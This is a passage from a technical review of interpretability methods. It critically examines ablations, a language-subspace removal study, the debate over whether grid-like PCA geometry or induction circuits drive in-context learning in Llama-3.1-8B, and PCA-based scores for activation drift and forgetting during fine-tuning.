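An ablation can also create combinations of values that no input would produce, as Rushing and Nanda warn. In the two-unit example, resample ablation can pair the first unit's value from one input with the second unit's value from another, giving a centred activation of (3, −3). This activation scores 4.24 on the second component, whereas no intact activation scores above 1.41.

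Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that swapping coordinates between activations eventually has this effect for almost any shape of cloud. For a disc of radius R, the swapped point can lie as far as R√2 from the centre. They also tested three common ways of editing activations. When they fitted PCA to the natural and edited vectors together, the edited vectors visibly departed from the natural ones. Measurements in the full space confirmed this, as the distance between the natural and edited distributions exceeded the distance between samples of natural activations.

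Such a departure is harmless if the next weight matrix A maps the added vector v to zero, because then A(h + v) = Ah and the following computation does not change. But it can activate pathways that the network does not normally use, and these may still produce the output the researcher expected. The size of the departure does not distinguish the two cases. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that there is no ground truth for real networks about which interventions succeed for the right reason.

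A control position can help show whether an edit's effect comes from general disruption. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared edited activations with the natural variation at the same token position. The edited vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99 to the originals, and their lengths changed by at most about 10%. The cosine bound is weak evidence against disruption, since 90% of natural pairs had cosines between 0.997 and 1. Edits one token later provide better evidence, because they moved the activations by a comparable amount but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence, which general disruption would not explain.

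The replacement value affects how much disruption an ablation adds. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the component carried about the current input, so any extra damage from one of them must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation does the least damage of the four because it uses the constant with the lowest average loss, and random replacements can't have a lower average loss than the best constant.

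Li and Janson tested the methods on a task in which GPT-2 small must identify who receives an object. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the choice of zero as the replacement value. However, finding the best constant, a*, requires training, and even a* may distort later layers' computations to some extent. Where optimal ablation is impractical, mean ablation is the better default on these figures. Rushing and Nanda also advise against zero ablation, because it changes the length of the stream most.

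### Removing language from activations

*Beyond Accuracy*, a study of language subspaces, shows that an ablation's effects on geometry, information and behaviour can differ widely. Earlier researchers had proposed that language-specific variation in a model's middle layers interferes with reasoning, so suppressing it should improve answers to mathematics problems. The paper tests whether the estimated subspaces capture the variation between translations, whether removing them removes the language information, and whether the model then performs better.

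The study compares the two estimators described earlier, the within-problem method (DIFFPCA) and the older method based on language averages (MEAN-SVD). The controls are ordinary PCA without language labels and random directions. The study fitted all of them to 7,500 competition problems in eleven languages, then tested them on 250 school problems in the same languages.

A subspace captures a share |Bᵀv|²/|v|² of the difference v between two translations of a problem, where the columns of B span the subspace. Capture was lowest a little past the middle of each model. Depending on the model, ten MEAN-SVD directions captured 24.0% to 44.8% of the variation on the school problems at that depth, and ten DIFFPCA directions captured 29.6% to 46.2%. DIFFPCA did better than ordinary PCA in all four models, but ordinary PCA came close, so much of the captured variation evidently lies along directions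 of high variance in general. In Qwen2.5-7B, a hundred random directions captured only 2.8% of the variation between translations of held-out competition problems.

The next test removed ten directions at one layer and measured how often a frozen probe, trained on intact activations, still classified the language correctly. Random guessing would be correct about 9% of the time.

| Model | MEAN-SVD | DIFFPCA | Ordinary PCA | Random |
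|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% |

Ordinary PCA disrupts the frozen probe about as much as the language-based methods do, so the disruption is not specific to language. With only the random control, the result would look like successful removal of language. Retrained probes named the language correctly at least 99.7% of the time in every condition.

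The theorem behind LEACE helps explain this. Removing all ten directions that separate the eleven language means on the competition problems makes those means equal, so a linear probe trained on those problems should fail. The study trained its probes on the school problems, where the language means must still have differed in other directions. An erasure guarantee for one set of texts may therefore not hold for another. These tests also cover only the ablation site, because the study did not pass the edited activations to later layers.

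A separate experiment on Qwen2.5-7B did let the edits affect the model's answers. While the model read the prompt, the experiment weakened the language component in layers 10 to 19 and strengthened it in layers 20 to 27. The study tried 37 configurations, varying the estimator, the number of directions, the strength and the type of edit. It measured accuracy and also joint accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and in the language of the problem.

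| Setting | Accuracy | Answers in the right language | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten MEAN-SVD directions, half strength | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One MEAN-SVD direction, standard strength | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The edit with the highest accuracy made the model answer in another language far more often. Twelve configurations raised accuracy, but only three raised joint accuracy. The best of these gained 1.60 points, but the study selected it on the same problems it used for evaluation, so the gain needs confirmation on new problems. Many answers also reached the 512-token limit, including 78.8% of the unedited model's answers in Telugu.

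The study then obtained similar gains without editing any activations. It kept each problem in its original language but gave Qwen2.5-7B worked examples in English. Accuracy rose by 1.78 points, and the share of answers in the right language fell by 64.71 points. With Chinese examples, accuracy rose by 3.42 points and the share fell by 95.45. Since switching to English or Chinese can also raise accuracy, higher accuracy after a language ablation is weak evidence that language-specific variation had been interfering with reasoning. In GLM-Z1, an explicit instruction to answer in the original language largely undid the switch. With that instruction, joint accuracy was about 2 points higher than with prompts entirely in the original language in one run, and about 2 points lower in another.

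## A test case: whether a grid visible in PCA plots helps the model

Ablations can test claims that began with a PCA plot, such as one about in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, gave a model a long list of words that followed a hidden grid, and a PCA plot of the model's activations came to look like that grid. They concluded that this arrangement enables the model to do the task. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, replied that the grid is a by-product of a simpler mechanism.

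### The word grid

The experimenters place 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4-by-4 grid. A random walk moves from each word to a horizontal or vertical neighbour, and the model's input is only the resulting list of words. The model should always predict a neighbour of the current word. Accuracy is the total probability it gives to those neighbours. Spreading the probability evenly over all 16 words would score about 19%.

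Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B. Each averaged the residual stream after layer 26 of 32 over recent occurrences of each word, then ran PCA on the 16 averages. The grid appeared in the plots as the list grew to 1,400 words. In Arditi's reproduction, accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words. Park and colleagues obtained similar plots for words on a ring and on a hexagonal lattice, and from other Llama and Gemma models.

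They also placed the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The first two components still showed the days in their usual order, and the scrambled ring appeared on the third and fourth. The model still learned to predict from the scrambled ring, so the plane with the most variance did not show the structure the task required.

### The argument that the grid enables the task

Park and colleagues first argue that the whole activation space has changed, since a two-dimensional plot can mislead. They measure the change with the Dirichlet energy:

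E = Σ A_ij |h_i − h_j|²

Here h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Low energy means neighbouring words have similar activations. The energy fell as the list grew. It would also fall if all the words merged into one point, but the plots show separate words, and standardised activations gave similar though noisier results.

A theorem connects the energy to PCA. Let D be the diagonal matrix of each word's number of neighbours. If the averages minimise the energy while their leading singular values stay above fixed, distinct minimums, their principal components match the eigenvectors of D − A with the smallest eigenvalues, excluding the constant eigenvector. Using two of these eigenvectors as coordinates is a standard way to draw a graph. The cosines between the model's first two components and these eigenvectors were 0.950 and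 0.954 for the word grid, and about 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice.

The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. From this, Park and colleagues infer an "emergent re-organization of representations that allows the model to perform well". The order of events fits that claim, but it would also fit if something else caused both the drop in energy and the rise in accuracy.

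They consider copying as an alternative and compare the model with an ideal memoriser, which is always right if the current word has appeared before. Their formula gives this memoriser 87% accuracy after 50 words on a grid of 25 words. The model improved slowly at first and then faster, which matches neither this memoriser nor a version that needs to see each word twice. The comparison rules out these two perfect copiers, but not an imperfect one whose predictions strengthen with each further example.

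Finally, they intervened on the activations in 1,000 contexts by replacing the current word's scores on the leading components with another word's average scores. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word on the grid 57% of the time when they replaced scores on two components and 68% when they replaced three, compared with 17% without an intervention and 16% with a random vector. Park and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and the causal relationship incomplete.

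The intervention shows that later layers use these components, but it does not show that they use them as a map. Each of the 16 words has its own position in the plane, so a position also identifies a word. Moving an activation to the position of "sand" may simply make later layers treat the current word as "sand" and retrieve what followed it.

### Induction heads and previous-token heads

Arditi's alternative relies on two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that earlier token into the current token's residual stream. An induction head attends from the current token to the positions that follow its earlier occurrences. Together they form an induction circuit, which predicts "bird" after "apple" if "bird" followed "apple" before. In a walk on the grid, every word that follows "apple" is one of its neighbours,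 so this prediction is always a valid next step.

Arditi found these heads using a method from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). The input is 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 again. In the second half, an induction head should attend 31 positions back, to the token that followed the current token's first appearance. A head's induction score is its average attention to that position, and its previous-token score is its average attention one position back. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads on each score and set the outputs of the top ones to zero.

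| Heads set to zero | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Visible |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | Visible |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

Ablating the top 32 induction heads leaves the grid in place but cuts accuracy by more than half, so the grid is not sufficient for good performance. Ablating the previous-token heads degrades both the grid and the accuracy, which is harder to interpret. The ablation may have destroyed a map that the model needs, or it may have damaged the copying circuit and the map separately. Showing that the model does not need the grid would require an ablation that breaks the grid while accuracy stays high, and none of these did that.

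The ablations support a weaker claim than the post's conference abstract, which states that induction circuits can fully explain performance. With the top 32 induction heads removed, accuracy is still about twice chance and still rises as the list grows. Lower-ranked induction heads may account for the remaining accuracy, or the model may use another method. The control is also fairly weak, because the random heads were not matched to the induction heads by layer.

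Arditi's post does not specify whether each plot uses refitted axes or those of the intact model, and this affects what a missing grid means. The grid could have rotated out of view if the axes are the intact model's, or dropped to lower components, as the scrambled week did, if they were refitted. Measuring the distances between the 16 averages in the full space would avoid both problems.

### Why mixing in neighbours produces a grid

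In the walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours. A previous-token head therefore adds information about a neighbour to every occurrence of "apple". Over many occurrences, the average activation for "apple" becomes roughly its own vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors.

Arditi tested this idea without a language model. He gave each of the 16 words a random vector e_i with 4096 dimensions, and PCA on these vectors showed no grid. He then mixed in the neighbours once:

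ẽ_i = e_i + (average of e_j over the neighbours j of word i)

PCA on the mixed vectors showed a clear grid.

The algebra explains why. With the original vectors as the rows of a matrix E, mixing multiplies E by M = I + D⁻¹A. The PCA scores depend only on the table of dot products between the rows, known as the Gram matrix:

(ME)(ME)ᵀ = M(EEᵀ)Mᵀ ≈ 4096·MMᵀ

The approximation holds because the random vectors each have a squared length close to 4096 and are nearly perpendicular, with typical dot products of about 64. The scores are therefore close to the leading eigenvectors of the centred MMᵀ, whichever random vectors were drawn.

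The simplest case is a ring of n words, where M adds to each word's value the average of the values on either side. M multiplies a wave with k cycles around the ring by 1 + cos(2πk/n) without changing its shape. It nearly doubles slow waves, because they barely change from one word to the next, and largely cancels fast waves, because they change sign between neighbours. With 10 words, the variance is proportional to 3.27 for the one-cycle waves, 1.71 for two cycles and 0.48 for three. The constant pattern has the largest value, 4, but centring removes it. The first two components are then a cosine and a sine with one cycle each, which together explain 60% of the variance. Plotting one against the other draws a circle.

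The same calculation for the 4-by-4 grid gives two equal leading eigenvalues of 3.23, followed by one of 2.31. One leading eigenvector rises steadily from left to right and the other from top to bottom. The left-to-right scores are −1, −0.51, 0.51 and 1 across each of the two middle rows, and −0.80, −0.39, 0.39 and 0.80 across the top and bottom rows. Plotting the left-to-right scores against the top-to-bottom scores gives a slightly bulging grid, and the two eigenvectors together explain 37% of the variance. Because their eigenvalues are equal, the grid can appear at any angle.

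This result weakens several of the earlier premises. The left-to-right scores have a cosine of 0.99 with the corresponding eigenvector of D − A, so the match that Park and colleagues found would also arise from mixing. A single mixing step also lowers the Dirichlet energy, as a share of the squared distances between all pairs of words, from 0.20 to 0.11. Park and colleagues attributed the model's grid being wider in the middle than at the edges to how often the walk visits the central words. But the mixed vectors also have their widest gaps in the middle, even though every word counts equally.

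Arditi acknowledges that the mixing rule simplifies what a head does. A real head multiplies the previous token's vector by a low-rank matrix before adding it. If the result pointed in a direction unrelated to the original vector, the variance of each wave on the 10-word ring would be proportional to 1 + cos²(2πk/n). The fastest wave would have the largest variance, so the first component would separate alternate words instead of helping to draw a circle. Arditi's plot of single activations suggests that the copied vectors keep some of their original direction. For example, when "math" follows "plane", its activation tends to lie between the averages for the two words.

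Previous-token heads alone also don't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, since they are active from the start of the list. Better averages don't explain the delay either, because Park and colleagues averaged over the 50 most recent words at every longer context length. Some process that depends on the length of the list must strengthen the arrangement, and Arditi leaves open what it is.

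### Removing the directions that contain the grid

In an informal replication, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) ablated the grid's directions instead of the heads. Ransome ran ten walks with the same words in the same places and took the first two principal components from each. A second PCA on these components gave three directions that held 93.3% of their variation. Removing those directions lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while accuracy was 89.7% after removing a random three-dimensional subspace.

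The drop of 20 points shows that the model uses something in these directions. The random subspace is a weak control, since activations barely vary along random directions. The ablation also pushes the 16 averages closer together as well as flattening their layout, so the drop could come from losing the grid or from making the words harder to distinguish. A better control would remove three directions that distinguish the words equally well without forming a grid.

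Ransome then combined this with an ablation of the top 32 "copy heads", apparently Arditi's previous-token heads, since the accuracies are similar. Removing the heads alone left an accuracy of 28%, and removing the subspace as well left 20%, barely above chance. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help. However, removing the heads had already disrupted the grid in Arditi's plot. Whatever the subspace still contributed is therefore probably not the grid, unless a faint version of it survived. (Ransome also describes Arditi's ablation of induction heads as destroying the geometry, when in fact the grid survived it.)

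Another of Ransome's measurements favours the mixing explanation. The plane that contains the grid was similar across walks with the same words in the same places. When the same words moved to new places, the planes were barely aligned. Mixing predicts this, because each word is then mixed with different neighbours.

### Patching and steering between two graphs

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) compared the grid with a ring of 16 words. They used 200 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt followed the grid, the other followed the ring, and both ended on the same word. Using activation patching, they copied the final word's residual stream from the model's run on the first prompt into its run on the second and measured how far the predictions moved towards the first prompt's graph.

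The predictions moved 60% of the way when the patch came after layer 16, 86% after layer 26 and 99% after layer 30. A value near 100% is almost guaranteed that late in the model, because the patch replaces the whole vector that the model is about to turn into its prediction. We would expect it whether the vector contained a map or a list of recalled words.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues therefore also looked at neighbours that the second prompt had never shown next to the final word. The patch favoured these neighbours too after layer 26, and more strongly after layer 30. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence against pure copying of transitions. But the patched activation comes from the first prompt, where a walk of 1,400 words crosses each link of the grid about 29 times in each direction. An induction circuit could have retrieved the neighbours from that walk, and the patch could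 then have transferred them to the second prompt.

Their steering experiment is more informative because it uses one vector for many prompts. The vector is the average activation for grid prompts minus the average for ring prompts. Adding five times this vector to new ring prompts moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid. A random vector of equal length moved them 2%, and a vector computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The activations therefore contain a general signal about which graph is in use that can influence the output. The vector had much less effect on individual neighbours that the prompt had not shown, so it is not a usable map.

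Copying could also explain further evidence from the same study. The model learned the ring faster than the grid, which the paper interprets as a preference for simpler structures. But a walk on a ring doubles back half the time, so it returns sooner to words it has already visited, which also helps a model that copies. In prompts that alternated between both graphs, PCA showed each graph on different components. The paper argues that copying would have produced a single blend, but it does not calculate what neighbour mixing gives for two overlaid graphs. The two graphs occupy perpendicular subspaces, but this adds no evidence because principal components are always perpendicular. For the ring, the paper's normalised energy was expected to fall with context but rose from 0.785 to 0.828, a change smaller than its stated uncertainty of 0.076.

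Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the graph operate together. Their steering result makes a role for the representation plausible, but the patching results are also consistent with copying alone.

### Cases where copying word pairs should fail

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tested Gemma-2-27B on a task that a model cannot solve by copying exact word pairs. Each of 16 hidden places on the grid had four words, and the walk displayed one of them at random. They withheld all transitions between certain pairs of words and then tested those pairs. The model still scored words from neighbouring places above the others.

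This rules out the strictest version of the copying account, at least for a larger model. A looser version is still possible, because the four words at each place had similar meanings. If the prompt showed that "dog" can follow "rain", a circuit that matches words by meaning could predict "dog" after "snow" without representing the grid. Hosseini and colleagues also note that they made no causal interventions, so they cannot tell whether the geometry they measured contributes to these predictions.

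*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case, a clear grid that the model fails to use. The paper defines a representation as inert in a given context if it plays no causal role in the model's response. In one experiment, four open-weight models continued a walk as part of their own reply. In another, the walk was in the user's message and the models had to reply with the next word. They did well in the first experiment and struggled in the second, although their activations reflected the grid equally well in both.

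An induction circuit would fail in the same way. In the second case, formatting tokens separate the walk from the reply, so an induction head at the position just before the answer would try to match a formatting token instead of the last word of the walk.

Lepori and colleagues also asked models to infer a rule such as "move two places down" from a few examples. On the 4-by-4 grid, the open-weight models reached about 40% accuracy. Some exceeded 75% when given explicit coordinates for every word, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5, did better on words arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. These results show that models often cannot apply the grid to a new task. They do not show whether the grid helps with the original task, which Park and colleagues and Ransome used for their interventions.

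A model may also build its geometry differently when the prompt states a rule. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context is King*, told models that the days of the week follow a new order, without giving any walks. In Gemma-31B, the distances between the days had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the usual one. Replacing one day's activation with another's made the model answer with the day that follows the substituted day in the new order. This effect was clean only in the larger models. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the original dispute, did not build the new geometry at all, so the finding does not show what its grid does.

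None of these experiments separates the effect of the grid's layout from the effect of the words' identities. An experiment could do so by shifting all the activations for each word by a fixed vector, chosen so that the 16 averages stay distinct but become equally far apart. A control would apply shifts of the same size that leave the grid intact. If accuracy stayed near 0.90 without the grid, the model would not need the layout. If accuracy fell much further than in the control, the layout would contribute to the predictions.

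## Tracking change through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually changes the weights in every layer at once. Researchers have to measure all of the resulting movement in the activations, whereas the movement at the site of an ablation follows from how the ablation is defined. They have used PCA to estimate how far the activations move and to find the directions of movement.

### The PCA shift score

Training a language model on one skill can make it worse at others, a problem known as forgetting. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied forgetting in models trained on mathematics. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example solutions, with reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own solutions and training reinforces the correct ones. Supervised fine-tuning often made models worse at other tasks,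 but reinforcement learning mostly did not. To explain the difference, the researchers measured how far each kind of training moved the activations, using a score called the PCA shift.

The calculation starts with a two-component PCA of the activations for a set of questions at each layer i. Let m_i1 and m_i2 be the original model's average scores on the two components, and m′_i1 and m′_i2 the updated model's. Huan and colleagues describe each layer of the updated model by the point (m′_i1 − m_i1, m′_i2), which is a change on the first axis and a plain average on the second. They average these points over all L layers to get a "representation center", do the same for the original model, and report the distance d between the two centres. The original model's first coordinate is always zero, and subtracting its second coordinate turns the second axis into a change as well, so the definition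 reduces to

d = √(a₁² + a₂²), where a_k = (1/L) Σ_i (m′_ik − m_ik)

The main comparison used Qwen3-14B-Base and 47,000 mathematics problems. The supervised versions were trained on correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, written either with long reasoning traces (its "thinking" mode) or without them. The table also includes three models that share this base. General-Reasoner is an existing model trained with reinforcement learning, and Huan and colleagues trained a supervised counterpart. Qwen3-14B is the developer's instruction-tuned version, used here in non-thinking mode. The last column gives average accuracy over four non-reasoning benchmarks, on which the base model averages 45.7%.

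| Model | Shift, math | Shift, other reasoning | Shift, non-reasoning | Accuracy, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2% |
| Supervised, with reasoning traces | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1% |
| General-Reasoner, reinforcement learning | 2.9 | 4.6 | 64.8 | 45.9% |
| Supervised, without traces | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0% |
| General-Reasoner, supervised | 7.9 | 10.5 | 118.2 | 23.3% |
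| Qwen3-14B, non-thinking | 40.4 | 13.9 | 129.8 | 70.1% |

On mathematics and other reasoning questions, reinforcement learning moved the activations about half as far as supervised tuning with traces. On non-reasoning questions the shifts were nearly equal, at 36.9 and 38.2, even though the models' abilities differ most there. The paper measures this difference in ability with a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on a group of tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. For non-reasoning tasks the index is +29.3 after reinforcement learning and −41.2 after supervised tuning with traces. The shifts on these tasks differ by only 3%, with no estimate of how much they vary between training runs, so they can't explain the gap in the index.

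The other models don't fit the explanation any better. Qwen3-14B moved furthest from the base on non-reasoning questions and scored highest on them. The reinforcement-learning version of General-Reasoner moved further than the supervised model with traces and was more than twice as accurate. Across all six models, the rank correlation between shift and accuracy is +0.2. If larger shifts reduced accuracy, the correlation should be strongly negative, though six models are too few to be conclusive.

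The index can also mislead when the gain in mathematics is small, because it divides by that gain. The supervised model without traces has an index of −250.2, compared with −41.2 for the model with traces, even though it kept more of its non-reasoning accuracy. Its average relative gain in mathematics was only 18%, while the model with traces gained 157%.

Part of the mismatch may arise because the score is computed from activations for the input questions, while much of the damage seems to appear as the model writes. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, for example, the supervised model deliberated at length about the instructions, including a stretch of 3,120 repetitive tokens, and never produced the email properly. The supervised model with traces scored 2.3% on a benchmark of telling true statements from hallucinated ones, where guessing should get about half right.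 A result this far below chance suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form, which is a different problem from losing the knowledge.

Measurements of the output separate the two kinds of training more clearly than PCA shifts do. KL divergence is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as those probabilities differ. On an instruction-following benchmark, it was 0.283 between the base model and the supervised model without traces, and 0.019 between the base model and the reinforcement-learning model. These values differ fifteenfold, while the two models' PCA shifts on non-reasoning questions differ threefold. Huan and colleagues also checked where each token written by a tuned model ranked among the base model's predictions. The average rank shift was 10.6 for the supervised model and 0.98 for the reinforcement-learning model.

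Even if the shifts are accurate, they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Both methods used similar amounts of data, but the supervised runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the reinforcement-learning run used 10⁻⁶. A learning rate fifty times higher could by itself move the activations further. A fairer comparison would include supervised models trained at several learning rates and measure the difference in shifts between models with equal gains in mathematics.

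### What the score can miss

The definition does not say which mean to subtract before projecting. If each model state has its own PCA, standard software subtracts that state's own mean, and d is then always zero, as shown earlier. The published values are not zero, so the code must have done something else, and anyone reusing the score would need to check the code to find out what.

If both states share the original model's two components and mean, each layer contributes the part of its mean shift Δ_i that lies in the plane of those components. If each state instead has its own components without centring, the first component tends to point from the origin towards the state's mean. The first coordinate of the layer's contribution is then roughly |μ′| − |μ|, the change in the length of the mean. For example, if the mean moved from (100, 0) to (100, 30), it would shift by 30, but its length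 would grow by only 4.4.

Averaging over layers before taking the distance also lets positive and negative values cancel. Suppose the mean moves by 10 along the first component in each of 40 layers. If all the components point the same way relative to the movement, d is 10. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and if half the components point the other way, the same movement gives d = 0. With random signs, a typical value would be 10/√40, or about 1.6. If the software chooses signs by a fixed convention, the result is repeatable but still arbitrary.

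Even with shared axes and a shared mean, d can't exceed the average length of Δ_i over the layers, and it can be much smaller. A large d is therefore evidence of movement, but d may also be small when the activations moved, because the movement cancelled across layers or lay outside the two components. Computing the length at each layer before averaging would prevent the cancellation, and keeping the full vector Δ_i would also remove the dependence on the components.

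The score also has the same units as the activations, so it depends on how large the activations are in a given model. Huan and colleagues computed it for a range of existing models and found values from 0.0 to 5,486 on non-reasoning questions. Of two models derived from the Qwen2.5-7B family, OpenThinker2-7B, trained with supervision, scored 5,486, and a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.6. A few extremely long activation vectors could produce scores in the thousands, and the definition specifies neither the token positions nor any scaling.

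Comparisons between models with the same base avoid differences in scale. Three supervised models in the survey started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Model | PCA shift, non-reasoning | Transferability index, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| LIMO-32B | 7.5 | −6.7 |
| S1.1-32B | 7.5 | −36.8 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 726.8 | −24.5 |

The size of the shift is a poor guide to how much a model forgot. OpenThinker2 moved almost a hundred times as far as S1.1 but has a less negative index, and two models with identical shifts have very different indices. Over the eight supervised models with both figures, the rank correlation between the size of the shift and the severity of the negative transfer is only 0.17. The size of the shift does give some indication of how a model was trained, since the models trained with reinforcement learning mostly have smaller shifts.

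### Where the score came from and where it went

Huan and colleagues credit the analysis to two earlier papers on forgetting. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) examined whether training a model to forget material removes it, and *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) examined whether models that seem to lose a skill have lost the underlying knowledge. Xiaoyu Xu, the first author of the unlearning paper, also carried out the PCA analysis for Huan and colleagues. The earlier purpose was to distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that a small change had made inaccessible. Ranking training methods by how much general ability they preserve is a more demanding use of the score.

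Wang, Duan and Du (2025) used the score again a few months later in *Improving Latent Reasoning in LLMs via Soft Concept Mixing*. Their method mixes a weighted average of word embeddings into the model's hidden states during reinforcement learning, and they used the score to show that this does not disturb the model's representations. On two models, they report shifts between 0.04 and 0.09 for their method and between 0.02 and 0.05 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and conclude that both kinds of training are stable.

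Their description, like the original one, applies PCA to each model state and does not specify the centring. One would expect scores this close to zero from light training, and Wang and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights for one pass through the data. But centring each state's activations separately would also force the score towards zero, however far the model had moved, leaving only rounding error. A simple way to distinguish these explanations is to add a vector of known length, along the first component, to all of the original model's activations at every layer and check whether the score equals that length.

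In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) cite the result to justify how they train models to recover from errors inserted into partial solutions. The model needs examples of successful repairs. A stronger model could supply them, but Li and colleagues have the model write its own. They argue that imitating text to which the model assigns very low probability requires larger changes to the model and can cause more drift in its activations. They cite Huan and colleagues for the claim about drift.

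They support the first part with their own measurement, in which the model assigned lower probabilities to repairs written by GPT-5 than to its own repairs of similar length. This may explain why reinforcement learning, which also trains on the model's own text, moves activations less. It does not show whether less movement means less forgetting.

### Measuring drift in the full space

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (May 2026) avoids most of these problems. It defines drift as the distance between average activations in the full space and uses a pooled PCA only for display. This distance does not depend on the signs of the components, and because both averages are in the same coordinates, it does not depend on centring either.

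The paper also tries to reduce drift, which provides a more direct test than comparing existing models. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

λ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

Here W₀ is an original weight matrix, W is its current version, and the columns of U and V are the 768 leading left and right singular vectors of W₀. The penalty discourages changes to the part of the matrix that connects its strongest input directions to its strongest output directions, but lets the rest change freely. The study fine-tuned three models on mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks from other areas.

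The penalty reduced the rotation of the weights and the drift of the activations. Average accuracy outside mathematics was higher than after ordinary fine-tuning in all three models, by 0.09 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.64 for Qwen2.5-3B. These results are compatible with the idea that drift causes forgetting, but the penalty changes what the model learns as well as how much it drifts.

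Results from the paper's other methods weaken the link between larger activation shifts and lower accuracy outside mathematics. Dynamic fine-tuning, which scales each token's training signal by the probability the model already gives that token, often moved the average activation of Qwen2.5-3B furthest in the plots, but the model it produced had the highest mean accuracy of the tuned models on the non-mathematics benchmarks.

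| Qwen2.5-3B | Mean accuracy over four attempts | Solved in at least one of four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47.3% | 64.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.1% | 65.3% |
| Importance-weighted fine-tuning | 41.6% | 63.2% |
| Dynamic fine-tuning | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| With the rotation penalty | 42.8% | 66.1% |

Dynamic fine-tuning did best by the first measure and worst by the second, so a single drift distance can't predict both. It also learned less mathematics, so large movement in the activations did not indicate successful training.

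Staying close to the original model is not always best. The study also tried a stronger penalty on any change to the weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, this kept accuracy outside mathematics at 55.2%, close to the original 55.3%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 51.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the training also improved other abilities, and the stronger penalty prevented most of that improvement. Accuracy rose from 40.6% before training to 41.1% with the stronger penalty and to 45.2% with the rotation penalty. Drift may therefore help or harm a model, depending on whether the mathematics training moves the activations in a direction that helps with other tasks.

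### What a high cosine similarity can hide

Studies of fine-tuning often report the cosine similarity between a token's activations before and after, and values near 1 seem to show that little has changed. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* found that these similarities were much higher than those between SAE coefficients. The gap could come partly from the way an SAE switches features on and off, and partly from a large component shared by all activations.

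Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector c of length 10 and a part of length 2 that depends on the input, at right angles to c. Fine-tuning leaves c alone and replaces the input-dependent part s with a new part s′ of the same length, at right angles to both c and s. The cosine similarity is then

(|c|² + s·s′) / (|c|² + |s|²) = 100/104 = 0.96

The similarity is still 0.96, even though everything that distinguished one input from another has changed direction. Subtracting c first reduces it to zero. With a smaller change, where the cosine between s and s′ is 0.5, the similarity before subtracting c would be 0.98.

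A cosine of 0.96 is also a larger change than it sounds. It corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, and if the two activations have equal lengths, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. How large a change this is in practice depends on how much activations normally differ between inputs. In the study of verbal confidence discussed earlier, 90% of natural pairs at one token position had cosines of at least 0.997, so 0.96 would have been unusually low there.

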